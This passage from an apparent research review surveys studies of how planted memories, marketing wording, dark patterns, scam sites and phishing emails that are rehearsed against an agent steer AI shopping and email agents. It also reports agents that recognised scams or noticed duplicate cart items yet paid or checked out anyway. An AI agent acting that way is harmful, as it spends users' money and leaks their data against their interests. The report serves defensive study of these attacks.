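It is also marketing, in its aim and often in its wording. Shops have always asked customers to remember them, and few people would object to a button labelled "Tell your assistant to trust us". The practice is wrong because the actual label offers a summary and doesn't mention the rest of the request. Visitors can see the full request by hovering over the link, but hardly anyone will. If the problem is missing consent, a simple remedy is for assistants to ask before they save anything from a request that a link filled in. Microsoft mainly advises users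 to check links before clicking and to review what their assistant has stored. It also says it has added protections to its own assistant, Copilot.

It is uncertain how well the buttons work. In Microsoft's illustration with a fictional website, the assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source afterwards. But Microsoft found that results varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in Copilot. It did not count how many people clicked, or test whether a planted memory changed a later recommendation. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is invented. The 50 requests show that companies are trying to plant preferences, but not whether this has gained them any customers.

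### Losses, and two ways to read the record

These reports document many attempts to steer agents, but none documents a person who lost money or data because a web page steered their agent. The closest case is OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated summary attributes financial losses to the two campaigns that Zscaler found. Zscaler's own report contains no such losses, only the payments in its sandbox and a wallet whose income it does not connect to any agent.

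Real losses could easily go unreported. A user who notices a $3 charge may assume that the agent made a mistake, and a user whose assistant was steered into recommending a particular purifier sees no sign of it.

If losses really are rare, it may be because attackers have had little reason to try. Google favours this explanation, arguing that injection used to be difficult and that the AI systems it reached often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. Agents still make under 1% of online purchases. The archive scans also ended in February 2026, seven months before Meta released Muse, so they cover a period when few agents had access to anything worth stealing. If this explanation is right, attacks will increase as people give agents more money and access.

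The other explanation is that the defences work. Most models in these tests ignored real injections that people had published. Of the 26 models Zscaler tested, 22 did not pay, even though they had no spending limit and the report mentions no safeguards. Supporters of layered safeguards can reasonably argue that finished products should do better still.

If defences, rather than criminals' lack of interest, were the main reason for the lack of losses, the web should contain many serious attempts that failed. Khodayari and Acharya found 13 attempts at data theft among 15,387 injections, and Google found mostly pranks and experiments. These findings fit a lack of interest better, at least up to early 2026. They are not conclusive, because good defences may also discourage criminals from trying, and both searches relied on stock phrases that a skilled attacker would avoid.

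Neither explanation covers the companies in Microsoft's report. They already had a reason to steer assistants, and a plugin made it cheap to try.

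## How far marketing and page design move agents' choices

Microsoft's report on planted memories left open whether the companies that planted them had gained any customers. Experiments can get closer to an answer, because a researcher who controls the shop can change one thing at a time and count how often the agent's choice changes.

### A simulated shop with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop whose results page showed eight products in two rows of four. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. An agent received a screenshot of the page and had to put one product in the cart. The researchers told it only that the user wanted a good product and had no particular requirements.

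The researchers generated 500 pages per category. They shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly attached three labels: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own recommendation) and a warning that only a few were left. They then gave each product a score and fitted its parts to the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

score = position + labels − a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

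chance of being chosen = e^score ÷ (sum of e^score over all eight products)

If the eight products were identical, an agent with no position bias would choose each position 12.5% of the time, but the fitted scores imply quite different rates.

| Model | Most favoured place | Share of choices | Least favoured place | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
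| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three models preferred the top row, but their column preferences differed, so no single position is best for every agent. A model's preference can also change with an update, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top after Google replaced the preview version with the official release.

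The next table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The stock warning made Gemini less likely to choose a product and had no clear effect on the other two models. All three were less likely to choose sponsored products, but a seller who pays for an advertisement usually also gets a better place on the page. By the fitted scores, if a product with a 10% chance of being chosen moved up a row and gained the sponsored label, its chance would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, provided the rest of the page stayed the same. With Gemini it would rise to only 11%, a gain that may not cover the cost of the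 advertisement.

Allouah and colleagues also calculated how much more a seller could charge without losing sales. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top would let the seller roughly double the price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and raise it by about 17% with Gemini. The "Overall Pick" label would allow an increase of between 65% and 138%.

Some of the agents' mistakes hurt the user directly. In a separate test, one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Larger differences in price or rating led to fewer mistakes.

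The mock shop had no product pages to open and the request was vague, so the agents had little to judge by except what was on the screen. Position might matter less when the user gives specific criteria, such as a quiet purifier with cheap filters.

### Two tabs and one extra sentence

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave agents a simpler choice. Each agent had two product pages open in browser tabs and had to add the better product to the cart. Software between the shop and the agent altered the pages before the agent saw them. In some trials it added one of ten sentences below one product's title, such as a "best seller" claim, a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter or a warning that the product was a limited edition. The team, mostly at MIT, ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models.

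The researchers used three sets of 50 product pairs. In the first set, the products could differ by up to 10 points out of 100 in rating and up to 50% in price. In the second, they had the same rating, and in the third, the software also made their prices equal. The table shows by how many percentage points each feature raised or lowered the chance that the agent chose a product.

| Model | Higher rating, first set | Lower price, first set | Extra sentence, first set | Extra sentence, equal rating and price |
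|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

GPT-5 and o3, which reason before they answer, mostly chose products by rating. The extra sentence had little influence on them unless ratings and prices were equal, in which case it often determined their choice. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought whichever product it viewed first, so these features had almost no effect on its choices.

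The figures in the last column are less alarming than they look, because they describe choices between products that the agent had few other reasons to tell apart. If two purifiers have the same price and appear equally good, choosing the "best seller" hurts the user only if the products differ in a way the listings don't show, such as the price of filters. The other seller loses a sale either way.

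The sentences' effects also varied a lot. Averaged over all models, the Wirecutter recommendation had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the "best seller" claim. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real saving, so an agent that responds to it is behaving sensibly. A real Wirecutter recommendation would also be useful information, but the researchers invented this one.

### The people in the MIT experiment

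Cherep and colleagues report that people had an average sensitivity of about 7%, lower than that of any model. The models ranged from about 13% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 31% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers recruited 30 people through Prolific, which pays participants in online studies. Each person made 50 choices in a simple two-option interface, with the same products and sentences that the agents saw.

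The human participants saw only the first set of pairs, so nobody knows how far a "best seller" claim would move people when rating and price are equal. On the first set, the effect was 9.9 points for people and 30.7 for GPT-4o, about three times as high. GPT-4o's 62.1 points came from pairs with equal rating and price, so that figure can't be compared with the one for people.

The 7% also averages the effects of viewing order, rating, price and the extra sentence, though a good shopper should respond to rating and price. The o3 model scores high on "sensitivity" mainly because it picks the product with the better rating, which is what many users would want. The extra sentence shifted the choices of nine of the 17 models, including o3 and GPT-5 Mini, less than it shifted people's. The paper's statement that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension is true of the average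 model but not of every model.

The human estimates are also imprecise. Only the extra sentence had a statistically significant effect, so a larger group might care more about price than these 30 people seemed to.

### What a label is worth in dollars

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure marketing cues in money instead. The agent sees two product cards with the same price, rating and specifications, and one card has an extra sentence. The researchers raise the price of that product in steps of a few percent, up to 26%, and record how often the agent still recommends it. They call the point where its share falls to half the price-equivalent:

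price-equivalent = the smallest premium g for which share(g) ≤ ½

One marketing sentence, tested on headphones, was "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." GPT-4o recommended the headphones with this sentence in all 144 trials when prices were equal, and half the time when they cost 12.9% more than the others. The sentence therefore offset a price difference of about $17 on a $130 pair. If GPT-4o treated purifiers the same way, a seller could add the sentence to a $150 purifier and charge about $19 more than a rival with an identical machine.

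The table shows why choices at equal prices are a poor guide to a cue's strength. All the figures are for GPT-4o and headphones.

| Sentence | Share chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% |
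| Recommended by audio experts | 100% | 19.8% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the other card says 1 out of 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

A sentence about a serial number tells the buyer nothing useful. At equal prices, the product with that sentence still won 99% of the time, because nothing else separated the two products. A 2% price difference was enough to cancel this effect. Canceling the effect of the expert recommendation took a price difference ten times as large, but a test at equal prices would have rated the two equally. Such a test can also rank sentences in the wrong order. The stock warning won more often than the sentence about buyers who keep the product, but a much smaller price difference canceled its effect. The two sentences in the last row state the same fact, so GPT-4o was responding only to the wording in that case.

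Position bias can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an agent look indifferent to a cue it may not have considered. Buecheler and colleagues place each product first in half of the trials, so an agent that always picks the first product chooses the one with the cue exactly half the time. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first product about 97% of the time, and the researchers left it out of their comparisons between models.

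Comparing models is difficult for another reason. In the simplest version of the theory,

price-equivalent = pull of the cue ÷ sensitivity to price,

so a model that barely notices prices gets a high figure even for a weak cue. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the "best seller" at more than double the price. But when neither product had a cue and one cost 10% more, it still picked the more expensive one 44% of the time. The three models in the next table almost never did that, so their figures are easier to compare.

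| Model | Best seller, over 10,000 customers | Recommended by audio experts | 9 out of 10 keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also tended to avoid the product with a stock warning, choosing it only 19% of the time when prices were equal. A seller who added the warning to every listing would gain a few sales from agents running GPT-4o but lose many from agents running Claude.

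GPT-4o's choices did depend on what the sentences meant. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 1.9% on a coffee machine, while one from coffee experts was worth 21.6%. The researchers also tested Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of writing text. Most cues, including the audio experts' recommendation, had little effect on its choices, but the claim about 100,000 customers was still worth 15.4%.

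The main audit had 113,472 trials across seven models, but each product category had only six pairs, so the results are less precise than the number of trials suggests. For the claim about 10,000 customers, the price-equivalent ranged from 10% to more than 26% depending on the pair. For the strongest claims, it shifted by up to about eight percentage points when the researchers reworded the request. The ranking of the cues was more stable than the exact percentages.

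A high price-equivalent also doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. If 100,000 people really chose the headphones, that is some evidence that they are good, and a careful buyer might pay a little more for them. The measure combines the effect of a cue's information with the effect of its persuasive wording, except in cases such as the last row of the first table, where both cards have the same information.

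These premiums are much smaller than the 65% to 138% that Allouah and colleagues found for the "Overall Pick" label. The models and labels differed, but the choice of products probably explains more of the gap. Products in the simulated shop differed in brand and features, which made a higher price easier to justify than when two products are otherwise identical and paying extra is plainly wasteful.

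### Rewritten listings and slanted reviews

Sellers can add a sentence to a product's description or rewrite all of it. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI system a screenshot of their shop and the market share of each product, and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing any features. They then compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most of the increase came from six of the 24 combinations of product and model, where the product gained 9 to 24 points. The other 18 showed no statistically significant change.

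*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a method that optimises a product's text for AI search engines without access to their inner workings. Its best strategy put the chosen product first 80.3% of the time, averaged over 15 product categories and four models with search. This advantage may not last. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one seller could gain by manipulating AI search assistants, but as more sellers did so, the assistants recommended everyone's products less often.

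Agents also read what other people write about products. Someone who asks for the best purifier may get an answer based on a few comparison articles, which can be written to favour a product. Alhamoud's *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* presents FramingBench, which tests 19 influence techniques from research on communication and advertising. It applies them to articles in 10 product areas, without altering the products' specifications, and measures how seven models' rankings change. Every model was susceptible, including GPT-5.4. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases.

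Fact-checking would not catch this kind of influence, because the specifications stay the same. An article could give the correct price of purifier B's filters and still present B as the obvious choice.

The same sort of wording can influence which software tools an agent uses. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between a tool with a neutral description and one with a marketed description. When the marketed description used superlatives, o4-mini chose that tool 99% of the time, DeepSeek 93% and Claude 48%. In a test of increasingly marketed descriptions, Claude chose the marketed tool 29% of the time at the final level. These results suggest that heavy marketing can make some models less likely to choose a tool, but the researchers had not planned the comparisons between models in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

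### Pop-ups and pre-ticked boxes

Dark patterns influence what an agent does more than what it thinks of a product. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built TrickyArena, a set of four websites: a shop, a streaming service, a news site and a health portal. They could switch 14 dark patterns on and off. One added a warranty to the cart with every purchase, and another showed a cookie notice with a large "accept" button and hid the option to refuse.

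One study ran six agents, all using GPT-4o, three times on each of 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern. On average, the agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time.

| Agent | Fell for the pattern | Avoided it and completed the task | Avoided it but failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| BrowserUse | 69.3% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| DoBrowser | 46.2% | 16.3% | 37.5% |
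| VisualWebArena | 31.4% | 12.9% | 55.7% |
| WebArena | 14.9% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| Agent-E | 12.1% | 21.6% | 66.3% |

Skyvern and BrowserUse were among the best agents at completing tasks when there were no dark patterns, but they were also the most susceptible to them. This is in large part because weaker agents never got far enough to be tricked, for example into buying an unwanted warranty at checkout. The researchers watched recordings of 50 runs in which weaker agents had failed the task but avoided the pattern, and in most of them the agent had got stuck or given up early. For all six agents, only 13% to 22% of runs went as the user would want.

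This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the tasks they completed, the three strongest agents still fell for the pattern 64% to 77% of the time, compared with 22% to 31% for the other three. However, the weaker agents may have completed mainly the easiest tasks, where the patterns were also easier to avoid. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that strong agents clear obstacles quickly to finish the task, and that the quickest way past a pop-up is often to press the button its designer wants them to press.

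Susceptibility also varied by model. Averaged over three of the agents, it was 51.3% with GPT-4o, 53.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding more patterns to a site made agents more likely to fall for at least one, including some they had avoided when each appeared alone. The 41% average weights every pattern equally, although most people would mind an agent accepting a cookie much less than being charged for a warranty.

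*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) is a better test of capable agents, because its agents completed nearly every task when the researchers removed the dark pattern. With the pattern in place, six agents fell for it 60% to 79% of the time on 600 generated tasks and 55% to 71% of the time on 100 tasks copied from real websites. People fell for the patterns about a third of the time. The similar results on the two sets of tasks suggest that the generated patterns weren't much better at fooling agents than real ones, even though an AI system had made them harder after watching another agent attempt the task.

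The two most effective types of pattern were obstacles, such as pop-ups that make prices hard to compare, and false signs of popularity. Cuvin and colleagues also report that larger models and more reasoning made agents more susceptible. Their main comparison doesn't show this clearly, because GPT-5 fell for 70.8% of the generated patterns and the older GPT-4o for 78.5%.

*SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 real consumer websites and tested five agents. The agents were most vulnerable to pre-selected options, trick wording and hidden information, but resisted more obvious patterns.

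### Warnings, reasoning and structured data

The simplest defence is to warn the agent. Allouah and colleagues told their agents to ignore position, but this made little difference. Ersoy and colleagues added warnings of increasing detail to the user's request. The most detailed warning named the dark pattern and explained how to avoid it. It reduced susceptibility the most, by 31.8%, but the agents still fell for the pattern 43.0% of the time. Real users would also rarely know in advance which dark pattern to warn about. Cuvin and colleagues found that neither prompts nor guardrail models, which check an agent's work for signs of an attack, consistently reduced susceptibility.

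More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In the MIT experiment, o3 and GPT-5 mostly ignored the extra sentence when they had ratings to go by, but relied on it heavily when ratings and prices were equal. They used a better rule for choosing, but the extra sentence still swayed them when that rule left the options tied.

Page design and marketing can still steer agents that receive structured data without pictures or page layout. Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with a plain ranked list of product data, much like the feeds that shops may offer to agents. Position still affected the agents' choices, as did the "Overall Pick" and "Sponsored" labels. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item in the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. For Jev, structured input increased the effect of the claim about 10,000 customers, which was worth 2.0% when Buecheler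 and colleagues supplied the product cards as ordinary text and 10.8% when they supplied them as structured data.

Position bias is probably the easiest to deal with, because an agent's maker can run each comparison twice with the order reversed. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), one model chose the first-listed product in both orders in 94 of 367 trials. An agent that noticed its choice had changed with the order could treat the products as tied or look for more information. Running each comparison twice doubles the computation, and it doesn't help against the effect of a label, which stays with the product in either order.

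Telling the agent what to value has worked better than telling it what to ignore. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of those recommendations nearly disappeared. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to prioritise price, the "Overall Pick" label had much less effect. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* finds that criteria stated by the user help against slanted articles, as does cleaning up the text before ranking. It also finds that standard defences against prompt injection are largely ineffective.

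But the agents in the MIT experiment treated a stated preference almost as an absolute rule. If the user was on a tight budget, price overrode nearly everything else. Such an agent would buy purifier B for its lower price, despite the expensive filters. To get a good result, the user has to name the right criteria, including costs a seller would rather not mention.

Another approach is to detect persuasive text. *SCI-Defense* (2026) uses a language model to score product descriptions on several kinds of pressure. It gives a low score to a plain statement that a product has a safety certificate, and a high score to a description that cites laboratories, experts and official rankings in quick succession. This should catch clumsy optimisation, but would probably miss a calmly worded false claim about the price of filters.

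*Don't Click That* (2026) proposes teaching agents to resist dark patterns, and *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) proposes that agents change a deceptive page's state before acting on it.

### What holds from one study to the next

The experiments all show that sellers and shops can change what an agent buys without giving it a command or altering the product. Endorsements from the shop, a review site or relevant experts usually make an agent more likely to choose a product, although their value ranges from almost nothing to more than the product's price.

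The studies disagree on much else. GPT-4o tended to recommend the first of two products in the price-equivalent study, but in the MIT experiment it favoured the one it had viewed second. Stock warnings made GPT-4o more likely to choose a product but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less likely to. Agents in the simulated shop were less likely to choose sponsored products, whereas most models in the earlier flight-booking study recommended them when the operator's instructions encouraged it. Sellers therefore can't rely on a fixed list of tricks, and developers can't assume that a new model will behave like one they have already tested.

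Most of these figures also describe models that developers have since replaced. The simulated shop used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and TrickyArena relied mainly on GPT-4o. Even Buecheler and colleagues, who collected data between June and September 2026, tested their full set of cues only on GPT-4o and Jev. FramingBench shows that a newer model, GPT-5.4, was still susceptible. The size of these effects in the agents people now shop with is unknown, and the reversal in Gemini 2.5 Flash after a single update is a reason not to estimate it from the older figures.

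## Whether agents are harder to protect than human assistants

A human assistant who shops for an employer also reads advertisements, slanted reviews and fraudulent emails, and falls for some of them. Employers cope by training staff, limiting what each person can spend and asking a second person to approve large payments. If agents made the same mistakes about as often, these measures would probably protect them too. But an agent that makes fewer mistakes than a person could still be harder to protect if thousands of copies made the same mistake at once.

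### How often people fall for phishing

The best evidence on people comes from phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to get people to click a harmful link or hand over a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and record who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of such tests. The median failure rate in a test was 10%, but more than 56% of employees clicked at least once during the study. The wording of the emails made a large difference, with dull ones fooling 1% to 2% of people and the most effective fooling more than 30%.

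*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing tests run on 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on about 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6% to the security team. When a test also asked for login details, 3.0% of people gave them. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) quotes lower, more recent median click rates of 1.4% for email tests and 2% for tests by phone.

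People also make mistakes, even when their only task is to spot phishing. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each sorted 146 emails and mistook 25.3% of the phishing emails for legitimate.

Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, and found that training cut the average failure rate by only 2%. Employees saw the training page only after clicking a bad link, and more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds.

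*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares human rates of 9% to 20% with a rate of more than 97% for email agents. The two rates measure different things because the agents' figure comes from developer instructions chosen to make them fail. A fair comparison would expose people and agents to the same material.

### People and agents on the same deceptive pages

Researchers have compared how often agents and people fall for dark patterns, though only with models from 2025 or earlier, and the two largest studies had different results. Cuvin and colleagues found that 200 people fell for about a third of the patterns, while the agents fell for well over half. In *SusBench*, 29 people fell for 32.5% of the patterns and the five agents fell for 32% to 38%, with no statistically detectable difference overall.

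People did equally badly in both studies, but the agents' results differed. Both studies used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which fell for 68% to 76% of Cuvin and colleagues' generated patterns but only 32% to 38% of those in *SusBench*. Since the models were the same, the choice of patterns and the software around the models must matter a lot.

Results for fake signs of popularity differ between studies. They fooled Cuvin and colleagues' agents 60% to 94% of the time and people 18% of the time, while in *SusBench* both agents and people nearly always resisted them. One possible reason is that *SusBench* used them to promote extras such as a free trial, which the agent had no reason to want, whereas a claim that many people are looking at an item bears more directly on what to buy.

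The *SusBench* participants were also young, with a median age of 25, and all shopped online every week. Older or less experienced shoppers might have done worse than the agents.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined why people and agents fail to handle manipulative designs. Its 22 participants and six agents had trouble with many of the same patterns, including pre-ticked options, confusing questions and hidden information. People skimmed the page or accepted what seemed like normal practice, whereas agents kept going with the task. When a shop added an extra item to the cart, 70% of people dealt with it, but four of the six agents did not. One of those four, which ran on Claude 3.7, noted the duplicate item and checked out anyway.

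### A sense of what is normal

Schneier and Raghavan think people have a better sense than agents of what is normal in a situation, and trace it to three layers of defence. Instinct helps people judge tone, motive and risk from little information, and makes them careful about anything they can't undo. From social experience, they know who has helped or cheated them. Institutions add procedures, approvals and a manager to ask. People interpret what they see and hear in light of who is asking and what is appropriate in their job. If something feels wrong, they stop and think again, which Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex.

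In their account, language models reduce all this to similarities between texts. Developers also train models to give an answer and to please the user, so a model tends to make a decision where a restaurant worker would ask the boss. They concede that people are often fooled too, especially by slow scams that gradually change the context. One caller who posed as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees.

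Schneier and Raghavan remark that a chatbot will correctly say a fast-food worker shouldn't hand over the cash, but may not apply this when it is doing the job itself. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the same thing by giving six models ordinary tasks on rebuilt versions of 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages. Each site showed a sign of fraud before the agent could pay or submit anything.

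The scams worked on 11% of attempts with GPT-5.6 Luna and 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with the other four models in between. But when the researchers asked the models whether each site was a scam, the models correctly identified 97% of the sites, including 95% of those that had fooled them. In 220 of the 492 cases where a scam worked, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent paid a 200-rouble fee to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus. Agents that raised a concern but went ahead mostly gave the user's request as their reason.

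This supports the idea that agents lack an interruption reflex, since the models could recognise the scams but often didn't stop. Part of the weakness also seems easy to reduce. Adding a one-sentence warning to the request that some websites may be scams cut successful scams by 24 percentage points across three models, though it also cut completed tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points.

The agents went ahead in 28% of scams that involved a payment, but in only 2% of those that involved handing over login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. No people took the ScamWorld test, so nobody knows whether a human assistant would have lost less money on these sites.

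### Ten thousand assistants and one hostile page

An average failure rate does not show how the failures are spread. Suppose 10,000 human assistants each read a hostile page, and each has an independent 3% chance of falling for it. About 300 will be fooled, and the total will almost always be between 250 and 350.

Now suppose 10,000 copies of one agent read the same page. Copies share the same model, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Say that 3 hostile pages in every 100 fool 97% of the copies, while the other 97 pages fool only 0.1%. The average number of copies fooled is

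0.03 × 9,700 + 0.97 × 10 ≈ 301,

which is practically the same as for people.

| | 10,000 people | 10,000 copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number fooled per page | 300 | 301 |
| Number fooled by a typical page | 250 to 350 | 10 |
| Number fooled by the worst pages | about 350 | 9,700 |
| Number fooled if the attacker tests pages first | about 300 | 9,700 |

On most pages, the agents do far better than the people. An attacker who published one page at random would usually fool only ten agents. But an attacker with a copy of the agent can test pages on it in private, and will need to try about 33 on average to find one that works. Testing pages on a person wouldn't help, because in this example every page is equally good at fooling people and one person's reaction doesn't help predict the next person's.

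Real people and real agents are both less extreme than this. People's mistakes are not independent, since the best email in Ho and colleagues' study fooled more than 30% of its readers. An attacker who knew which email that was could expect to fool about 3,000 people in 10,000. Copies of an agent don't always behave alike. When Cuvin and colleagues ran each task ten times, the same agent could take different routes and get different results. In Gray Swan's competition, a successful attack on a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time. If it worked exactly half the time, a tested page would fool 5,000 copies in 10,000. That is still more than the 3,000 people, but the gap is much smaller than in the table.

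### Rehearsing in private

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by rehearsing. They gave six email agents phishing messages from old public collections, and the agents caught every one. A program then repeatedly revised its instructions for writing phishing emails, tested the resulting emails on one agent, and kept a revision only if that agent did worse. The emails relied only on persuasion and contained no injected commands.

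After this practice, four of the six agents did much worse. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed phishing, harmful compliance and general accuracy, where higher is worse, Qwen3.7-Plus went from 0.12 with emails written without practice to 0.95. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed. The researchers also combined what had worked into one general method and tried it on nine other agents. Four of them caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%, while most of the others resisted well. The email batches were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but some models mostly failed and others mostly resisted, much as in the worked example.

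The study also goes against Schneier and Raghavan's claim that models fall for a false sense of urgency that wouldn't fool a child. Tan and colleagues wrote emails that relied on authority and urgency, and both agents they tested caught all of them. Friendly messages that seemed to continue work already under way fooled the agents more often. Honest colleagues send such messages every day, so an agent can't simply treat them as suspicious.

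Criminals can also test attacks on people by sending different versions of an email to many strangers, but some recipients may report them. At the reporting rate in Hydari and colleagues' data, a test on 100 employees would have a 99.7% chance of producing at least one report, if each person decided independently whether to report. An attacker can test on their own agent without it alerting the intended victims.

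### Hidden text, speed and access

An agent can also read text that a person never sees, although developers can largely prevent this by removing invisible text or giving the agent only screenshots. But an agent limited to screenshots loses useful information from the page's code. In *SusBench*, agents that received page elements as well as screenshots avoided 93% to 100% of pop-up advertisements, compared with 86% for people and 66% for agents that received only screenshots. The close button was sometimes hard to see on the screen but easy to find in the code.

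Agents act faster than human assistants, which leaves less time for anyone to step in. When a scam worked in *ScamWorld*, the agent typically took only two actions between seeing the sign of fraud and paying or handing over the data. Software can slow this down, for instance by holding every order from an unfamiliar shop for an hour.

Giving an agent wide access is also a choice. Few employers would give a new assistant the passwords to their email, bank and shopping accounts on the first day, and nobody has to give them to an agent. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that an agent can be fast, smart or secure, but only two of the three. For a drive-through, they would choose a fast and secure agent that is trained narrowly on food orders and passes everything else to a manager. This design would be hard to copy for a shopping agent, whose appeal is that it can deal with any shop.

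### Memory and punishment

Many agents start each task with no memory of having been fooled. That is less of a disadvantage if people don't learn much from being fooled either. In Hydari and colleagues' data, people who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of the difference arose because some people are more likely to click in general. After adjusting for that, the researchers still estimate that clicking once and then seeing a training page made people 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click the next time. But these tests cost people nothing, and someone who has lost money may well be more careful afterwards.

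A human assistant can feel ashamed or lose their job, while an agent has no job to lose. When Wu and colleagues told agents that their payments were real and irreversible, successful scams fell by only one percentage point; warning them about scams had a far larger effect. People may respond similarly. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study in which emails threatening consequences for failing future phishing tests worked as well as training, apparently because both reminded people that phishing exists. Threats are probably more useful against an assistant who is tempted to steal or take bribes. The equivalent risk with an agent is that its maker takes commissions, and courts can punish the company for that.

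Developers can also train a model with rewards and penalties, which resembles disciplining a human assistant. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for checking claims and penalising it for unsafe transfers. The share of conversational scams that worked on it fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. That is a much larger change than anyone has achieved by sending employees to a training page, and a developer can update every copy of the model on the same day.

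### Checks that agents could make but mostly don't

An agent doesn't get tired or distracted, and it could check every claim in an email against its user's records. Hydari and colleagues cite research showing that multitasking makes people much worse at detecting phishing, so an agent should have an advantage over a human assistant.

A study by He and colleagues tested whether agents check a scammer's claims. In the simulation, an attacker posing as a trusted contact messaged the agent and gradually asked for money or secrets. The agent had access to contacts, messages and transaction records, and in half the tasks it could call a family member who would truthfully deny the story. On the Chinese tasks, the 11 models made only 7% to 32% of the checks needed to verify the attackers' claims. DeepSeek-v4 made the most checks and still fell for 75% of the scams. GPT-6 made 14% of the checks and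 fell for 17% of the scams, the lowest rate of any model without extra safety instructions, so it must have relied mostly on refusing.

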